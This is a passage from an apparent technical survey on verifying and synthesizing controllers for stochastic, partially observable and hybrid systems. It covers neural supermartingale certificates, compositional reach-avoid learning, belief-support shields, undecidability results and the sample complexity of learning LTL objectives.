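A one-in-ten risk is too high for most machines that could hurt someone, but a higher p makes the check much harder. V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) between the starting states and the hazard, so raising p makes V steeper, and a steeper function needs a finer grid.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to ln(1/(1 − p)). If the starting states and the hazard are 0.5 apart, the smallest possible Lipschitz constants are as follows.

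| Required probability p | Ordinary certificate | Logarithmic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 9.2 |
| 0.999999 | about 2 million | 27.6 |

The exponential of the trained network is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the same proof applies.

Badings and colleagues also found a way to compute a tighter bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, which is too hard to compute exactly. The usual method multiplies a bound for each layer, as if every layer could stretch its input as much as possible at the same time. For one small network, the usual method gives a bound of 10, while theirs gives 4. With both improvements, they verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

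### Certifying a route in stages

The method may be unable to certify a single controller for a long task. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) splits such a task into a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are reach-avoid tasks. Its algorithm, CLAPS, learns a controller and a certificate for each edge that might be useful. Each certificate covers every state in the region where its edge begins, so the next controller can take over wherever in that region the previous one arrives. The probability of completing a route is therefore at least the product of the probabilities certified for its edges.

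They tested CLAPS on a square divided into nine rooms, where an agent had to get from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. The original method could not certify a single controller for the whole journey. CLAPS found a route in three stages, with certified probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33% for the whole route. Each stage had a time limit of four hours. In the simulated runs they show, the agent never hit a wall, so its true success rate may be much higher than 33%.

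With ten stages at 90% each, the guarantee for the route would be only 35%, and a guarantee of 90% would require about 99% for each stage. CLAPS therefore uses a tighter bound that follows from the same kind of certificate. Let λ be the hazard level. If V can change only by a limited amount per step, it needs at least some number N of steps to climb from 1 to λ. If its expected value also shrinks by a factor γ < 1 at each step, the risk is at most

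γᴺ/λ

instead of 1/λ. For λ = 10, γ = 0.99 and a largest change of 0.5 per step, N is 18 and the guaranteed probability rises from 0.9 to 0.917. The paper's table gives 0.918 because it uses N = 20.

For λ = 100 and the same γ, the guaranteed probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9986. But V must fall by 1% of its value at each step, a drop of almost 1 when V is near the hazard level. If the certificate ensures a fall of only 0.01 per step, the paper's conversion gives γ = 0.9999, and the bound on the risk drops only from 1% to 0.98%.

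### Tasks that never end

The graphs in CLAPS have no loops, so they cannot describe tasks that recur forever. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate for all omega-regular requirements in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*. They express each requirement with pairs of sets, A and B. A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For "return to the charger again and again", A contains every state and B is the charger. For "if requests keep coming, keep answering them", A contains the requests and B contains the answers.

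Each pair needs its own non-negative function V, which must behave as follows on average:

- In A but outside B, V falls by at least a fixed amount ε.
- In B, V may rise by up to a fixed amount M.
- Everywhere else, V does not rise.

If a run kept returning to A but stopped visiting B, V would keep falling with nothing to raise it, which is impossible for a non-negative function. A convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund turns this intuition into a proof that the run satisfies the pair with probability one. For most requirements, the state must also include that of an automaton that tracks progress through the task.

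In one example, a number x starts at 100, and each step halves it and adds random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. It must never drop below −1 and must eventually stay between −1 and 1. Because the noise is bounded, if x is at least −0.2, the next value is too. This invariant keeps x well above −1. While x is 1 or more, the certificate x + 1 falls by at least 0.5 per step on average, so x eventually drops below 1 and then stays there. x therefore meets both requirements with probability one.

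Abate and colleagues use a solver rather than neural networks. The designer chooses the form of the certificate, such as a linear function for each state of the automaton, and the solver finds the coefficients. The 11 small benchmarks took between 0.09 and 29 seconds. In one, a controller had to keep a room below 310 kelvin and ensure that if the room was cold infinitely often, it was also hot infinitely often. Finding the controller, the invariant and the certificate together took 28.6 seconds. When a shield already kept the temperature safe and the designer supplied the invariant, the search took 4.6 seconds.

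These certificates can only prove that a requirement holds with probability one. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gave the first supermartingale certificate that proves an omega-regular requirement holds with a stated probability below one. Its automated search applies to systems and controllers described by polynomial inequalities.

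### What a failed search shows

When the method of Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues runs out of time, it returns "Unknown", though a good controller may still exist. For example, the method failed to repair the poorly trained pendulum controller but certified a probability of 92.1% when it started from a better one.

A counterexample from the verifier is a place where the proposed V fails the check, not a run in which the robot crashes, so it does not prove that the controller is bad. Badings and colleagues distinguish violations that prove V is not a certificate from those that might disappear on a finer grid. Their verifier refines the grid only around the second kind, and returns to training if it finds any of the first. Even then, a different V might work for the same controller.

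A controller can meet the required probability even when no certificate can prove it. If the cart moves closer to its target or further away with probability one half each, its chance of safe arrival is exactly 90%. No reach-avoid supermartingale can prove this, because the required fall of ε per step would imply a probability slightly above 90%. But the function x − 0.01x(x − 1) starts at 1, falls by 0.01 per step on average and is 9.1 at the hazard, so it proves a probability of at least 89%. A designer whose search fails at one threshold should therefore try a slightly lower one.

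A failed search is more informative when the designer has fixed the form of the certificate. The algorithm of Abate and colleagues finds a linear or polynomial certificate of a given degree whenever one exists, so if it finishes without finding one, no certificate of that form exists for the controllers it considered. A more flexible form may still succeed. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the condition that V is never negative, which substantially raised the success rate in its experiments.

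Simulation can provide evidence that a controller is unsafe. In the nine rooms, the one controller the method could not certify occasionally hit a wall, and enough simulated runs would show how often it does.

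## When the guarantee cannot be computed or learned

A failed certificate search does not show whether a good controller exists. In a finite game where the controller always sees the current state, synthesis can prove that no controller meets the specification, and the only obstacle is computing time.

The time synthesis takes depends on the requirement. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gave the first quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games, and *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) established the complexity of synthesis for full LTL. The other complexity results come from works described earlier.

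| Requirement | Time, up to a constant factor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, reach-avoid | edges | *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* |
| Repeated reachability | states × edges | *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* |
| GR(1) | promises × goals × states × edges | Bloem and colleagues |
| Parity with d different numbers | a polynomial × states^(log d) | Calude and colleagues |
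| Full LTL | doubly exponential in the length of the formula | Pnueli and Rosner |

For a game with 10,000 states and 50,000 edges, the first three rows give 50,000 steps, 500 million steps and 6 billion steps, the last with three promises and four goals.

The last row uses the size of the formula instead of the size of the game, because the solver first has to turn the formula into an automaton. If a formula of length k needs an automaton with 2^(2^k) states, the automaton has about 4 billion states for k = 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ for k = 10. In *Synthesis of Reactive Switching Protocols From Temporal Logic Specifications*, Liu, Ozay and colleagues (2013) therefore restrict themselves to GR(1) when they compute rules for switching a machine between modes, such as the gears of a car.

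These computations all end, but they may not if the controller can't see the whole state or if there are infinitely many states. If nobody knows how the environment behaves, the game can't be defined, so it can't be solved.

### A parcel behind one of two doors

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations that may fit several states. Its belief gives the probability of each state, given its past observations and actions.

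Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and opening the wrong door releases a hazard. The robot has a sensor that points to the correct door with probability 0.8, independently for each reading. Each reading multiplies the odds on the door it points to by four. If the robot waits until one door is four readings ahead, the odds on that door are 256 to 1, and opening it succeeds with probability 256/257, or about 99.6%.

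A larger lead makes success more likely, and the robot will almost surely obtain any lead it waits for. It can therefore bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to one, but not to exactly one, because no number of readings rules out the other door.

To decide whether an agent can succeed almost surely, an algorithm needs only the set of states that are currently possible, called the belief support. For example, the belief support is {left, right} whether the left door has a probability of 50% or 99.6%. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, so the problem becomes finite. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) states that deciding almost-sure reach-avoid is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time.

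Whether the agent can succeed with a probability above 0.99 depends on the exact belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can answer such questions for every POMDP, although a short calculation gives the answer for the two doors. A computer can calculate the best probability of success within one step, then two steps, and so on. This search eventually finds a policy that exceeds the threshold if one exists. Otherwise it never ends, because a longer plan might always do better.

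Gimbert and Oualhadj showed in 2010 that it is also undecidable whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to probability one, as the robot at the doors can. In the team games of Brice and colleagues, the same question is decidable and NP-complete, even though the robots can't see each other's random choices.

For some requirements, such as staying in the target forever from some point on, even whether an agent can succeed almost surely in a POMDP is undecidable. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) study POMDPs that repeatedly reveal the exact state to the agent, and identify cases where the question is decidable and an algorithm can find the exact answer from belief supports alone.

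Synthesis can also become undecidable when several controllers each see only part of the situation. For safety properties, Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a method that searches for larger and larger sets of input sequences that no group of controllers can answer correctly. It eventually proves that an unrealizable specification is unrealizable, but it may run forever on a realizable one. The POMDP search has the opposite limitation, since it can confirm only that a solution exists.

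### Shielding with belief supports

Carr and colleagues avoid the undecidable question by building shields for almost-sure reach-avoid. After each action and observation, the shield computes the belief support, which is the set of states that are now possible. It allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is winning.

In the example with two doors, {left, right} is not a winning support, so no such shield exists. Suppose we add a window through which the robot sees the parcel with probability 0.1 each time it looks. A shield then exists. It allows the robot to look through the window or use its sensor, but blocks both doors until the robot has seen the parcel. After that, it allows only the correct door.

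This shield preserves liveness but does not enforce it, so the robot could read its sensor forever. Carr and colleagues guarantee that the robot reaches the goal only under fair policies, which take every allowed action infinitely often in any state they visit infinitely often. A fair policy reaches the goal almost surely, but it may take arbitrarily long.

The shield needs only the graph of possible transitions, without their probabilities. The graph can include transitions that never happen if the task is only to avoid a hazard, but it must be exact for reach-avoid tasks. If the window is painted over but the graph still includes a transition in which the robot sees through it, the shield keeps the robot safe, but the robot keeps looking forever without seeing anything.

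The number of belief supports grows exponentially with the number of states in the graph. One test problem has 270 states and so about 2 × 10⁸¹ sets of states, far too many to list. Carr and colleagues computed a shield for it in 6 seconds with a satisfiability solver, which searches for variable values that make a logical formula true.

They trained agents on six small grid problems, with at most one violation per episode. The table gives averages over the six problems for 5,000 episodes with the REINFORCE learning algorithm.

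| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Agents trained with a shield behaved more safely without it than agents that never had one, especially if the shield was phased out gradually. This differs from the Snake experiments of Könighofer and colleagues. Phasing out the shield lets the agent experience some penalties for actions the shield used to block, while the shield still prevents most of the harm.

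Progress was less reliable. In one problem, an agent had to cross a grid without meeting patrolling robots. Without a shield, it learned to stay in a corner the patrols could not reach and earned an average reward of −100, while the best policy earns +991. In another problem, an agent that moved at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one.

### A computer made of moving parts

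A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, like a heater that switches on and off. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) showed that reachability is undecidable even for simple classes of these systems, which means no algorithm can determine for all of them whether the system ever enters a given set of states.

This is because such a system can act as a computer. A single position x can store a whole number n as x = 2⁻ⁿ. Halving x adds one to the number, doubling x subtracts one, and x = 1 means zero. Two such counters and a finite list of instructions, stored as modes, are enough to run any computer program. If an algorithm could always determine whether the system reaches the mode for "stop", it could also determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Noise would soon ruin the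 counters in a physical machine, but a method that handled every hybrid model would have to handle these noise-free ones too.

Some continuous systems have an exact finite model, called a finite bisimulation. It divides the states into cells so that any two points in the same cell can move to the same cells. *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* (2020) reports that such a model makes it decidable whether a discrete-time linear system satisfies an LTL formula, if the system's inputs can steer it to any state. *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems* (2012) constructs these models, within a bounded region, for systems that switch between stable linear modes.

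For most other systems, tools use an approximate finite model. They divide the state space into cells and solve the resulting game. If the controller can't win, they use smaller cells and try again. Liu and colleagues include every transition that the real system might make and let an opponent choose among them, so a controller that wins this game also works on the real system. But a controller may lose because of a transition that the real system can't make from its actual position.

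### Loops that the real system does not have

This approximation is a particular problem for progress because it can make a reachable target appear unreachable. Suppose a marble lies at a distance x from the top of a hill, x doubles at each step, and the target is x ≥ 1. A coarse model has one cell for all positions between 0 and 1 and another for the target. From some positions in the first cell, the marble reaches the target in one step, and from others it stays in the cell, so the model gives the cell a loop to itself. The opponent can take this loop forever, so the model cannot guarantee that the marble reaches the target.

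The loop would not affect safety, because a run that stays in a safe cell never reaches a hazard. But it does block progress, because it allows a run to stay in the cell forever instead of only being delayed there.

Dividing the cell at ½ removes the loop from the upper half, which leads to the target in one step, but the lower half still has a loop. After 20 such divisions, the model correctly classifies all except the last millionth of the slope. The cell next to the top always has a loop, however many divisions are made.

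Rousse, Meyer and Dimarogonas (2017), in *Using progress sets on non-deterministic transition systems for multiple UAV motion planning*, describe two common treatments of loops, neither of which gives the right answer for the marble. One rejects every plan that might loop, as in the model above. The other assumes fairness, meaning that every possible transition eventually happens. This is reasonable when each transition has a positive probability at every attempt, but a loop in the model of a physical system may correspond to a real equilibrium or a stable orbit. A marble exactly at the top of the hill stays there forever, but assuming fairness for every transition would imply that it eventually rolls down.

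The remedy is to record which loops the real system must leave. The designer can give the top its own cell and put all other positions below 1 in a second cell. The designer can then prove that the marble must leave the second cell, because −log₂ x is positive there and falls by exactly one per step. With this fact recorded, the model correctly shows that the marble reaches the target from every position except the top.

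Rousse and colleagues call the list of such facts a progress set. Each entry m is a set of pairs, each consisting of a cell and a control. A run is possible only if

the pairs that occur infinitely often in it are not all in m.

The run may return to m any number of times, as long as it leaves each time. The entry has to include the control because a car, for example, must eventually leave a stretch of road if it keeps driving, but can stay there forever if it brakes.

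The reach-avoid computation then needs one more way to add states. If X is the set of states already known to be winning, the computation finds the largest set W of non-hazard states in an entry from which the entry's controls keep the run in W or take it into X. It adds W to X because the run can't stay in W forever. The GR(1) algorithm uses a similar argument to allow waiting.

In *Computing Augmented Finite Transition Systems to Synthesize Switching Protocols*, Ozay, Liu and colleagues (2013) add liveness conditions of this kind to models of systems with polynomial equations of motion. They compute the models with sum-of-squares methods, which prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Rousse and colleagues work backwards from the goal, adding groups of cells that the run must leave for cells already known to be winning. They tested this method on a surveillance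 task with two drones. The method covers only LTL formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express, which include "visit this area again and again" but not "eventually stay here forever".

The same difficulty arises in software. Azzopardi, Piterman and colleagues (2023), in *LTL Synthesis on Infinite-State Arenas defined by Programs*, note that earlier methods for full LTL may refine their models forever if the number of steps depends on an unbounded variable. Suppose a user enters a number n and the program must complete n jobs, one at a time. A model that records only whether jobs remain contains a loop in which they always do. Adding separate states for one job left, two jobs left and so on never covers every n. To rule out the loop for every n, the method needs the fact that a whole number can't keep decreasing and stay above zero.

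Refinement can sometimes prove that no controller exists. To check this, the tool lets the controller, instead of the opponent, choose among the uncertain transitions. If the controller still loses, it also loses in the real system, and the tool can stop. Some cells may remain uncertain however often the tool divides them.

### Two worlds that look alike

A learning agent may have no model of its environment, only samples of what its actions do. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask whether such an agent can learn to satisfy an LTL formula from a bounded number of samples. For any ε and δ, the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The bound may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on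 the unknown transition probabilities.

Suppose a robot has two buttons and must eventually get home. In world 1, pressing the left button takes it home with probability one in a million, and pressing the right button drops it into a pit with the same probability. Otherwise, the robot stays where it is. In world 2, the buttons are swapped. In both worlds, the robot can't leave home or the pit once it gets there.

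In either world, a robot that always presses the correct button almost surely gets home, and one that always presses the wrong button almost surely ends up in the pit. The two worlds look identical until the robot sees one of the rare transitions, and the chance of seeing one in 1,000 attempts is about 0.1%.

Without that information, no policy is good in both worlds. The button press that moves the robot from its starting position takes it home in one world and into the pit in the other, so its probabilities of success in the two worlds add up to one. For any ε below one half, a learner that has seen no rare transition must fail with probability at least one half in one of the worlds.

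The chance of seeing no rare transition in N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the probability of the transition. The learner therefore needs (1 − p)ᴺ / 2 ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Probability p of the transition | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 |
| 1 in a million | about 1.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1.6 billion |

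Every row has the same three states, two buttons and formula, so a number of samples fixed in advance would have to work for all of them, however small p is.

A deadline removes the problem. If the robot must get home within 100 steps, even the correct button succeeds with a probability of only about 0.0001, so pressing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most that much. In general, a transition too rare to appear in the samples has little effect over a fixed number of steps, but can determine the outcome when time is unlimited.

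Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense exactly when it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Never fall into the pit" is a safety property, but the same two worlds show that it isn't learnable. The learner would see a violation at once, but it can't tell from a lack of accidents which button is safe.

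They construct a similar pair of worlds for any other formula that is not finitary. There is always some behaviour that would give one verdict if it repeated forever, but from which the run could switch at any time to a continuation that gives the opposite verdict. For example, if the requirement is to charge again and again, the robot can charge at the start and at home, but never in the pit.

The result holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms. The rarer the decisive transition, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a nearly optimal policy in 90% of attempts. In practice, the probability p of that transition is unknown, so the user can't tell when the agent has trained for long enough.

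### Knowing something about the environment

The theorem assumes that one learner must work in every environment. If the designer knows the transition graph, the problem of the robot with two buttons disappears, because the graph shows which button can lead home. The shields of Carr and colleagues and the STARs of Anand and colleagues both rely on such a graph.

Knowing the graph is not always enough when success is uncertain. Suppose the left button leads home with probability two in a million and into the pit with probability one in a million, and the right button has these probabilities reversed. Always pressing the left button succeeds with probability 2/3, and always pressing the right one with probability 1/3. Swapping the buttons leaves the graph unchanged, so the learner still needs samples to tell the two worlds apart, and again no fixed number of samples is always enough.

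Yang and colleagues mention another approach, by Brázdil and others, that assumes a known lower bound on every positive transition probability. If that bound is one in a thousand, the chance of missing a particular possible transition in 4,603 attempts is less than 1%. The learner can therefore plan how many samples to take. But the guarantee depends on the bound being correct, and samples alone may not reveal that it is wrong. If the transition's true probability is one in a million, 4,603 attempts will miss it more than 99% of the time.

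An algorithm by Ashok and others also relies on such a bound, but it reports the accuracy ε it has reached when its time runs out, rather than guaranteeing a particular accuracy in advance. In the worst case, ε is 1, which provides no guarantee.

### Changing what the agent has to achieve

Discounted logics give later events less weight. In geometric LTL, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, each temporal operator applies only for a random length of time. Suppose the robot's "eventually" has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending after each step. Even the correct button then has a value of only about 0.01. A learner can therefore ignore the choice and still be within 0.01 of the best value under the discounted requirement, which gives getting home very little weight.

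Other methods use discounted requirements that approach ordinary LTL as the discount parameter approaches its limit. For some, a value short of the limit gives the best LTL policy, but finding that value requires knowing the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the discounted requirements are learnable for any fixed parameter value.

*Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) uses the average reward per step instead of a discount, which avoids the slow learning that a discount factor close to one causes. The method learns in a single continuing run, without returning the agent to its starting state.

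The method applies to absolute liveness requirements, such as "return to the charger again and again", which no finite beginning of a run can spoil. It doesn't apply to reach-avoid requirements, because touching the hazard spoils them for good. The method therefore covers progress, and the designer has to ensure safety another way, such as with a shield.

The environment must also be communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. Tracking the requirement with an automaton can destroy this property, because the automaton may enter a state it never leaves. Kazemi and colleagues design the rewards and the automaton so that the combined system remains communicating. In their experiments, this worked better than competing methods with discounted rewards.

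The world with the pit is not communicating, because the robot cannot leave the pit. If it could climb out, a wrong choice would only delay it, and even a robot that pressed buttons at random would almost surely get home. But long-run convergence is a weaker guarantee than a sample limit fixed in advance. With one-in-a-million transitions, the robot would still need about a million steps on average to see what either button does.
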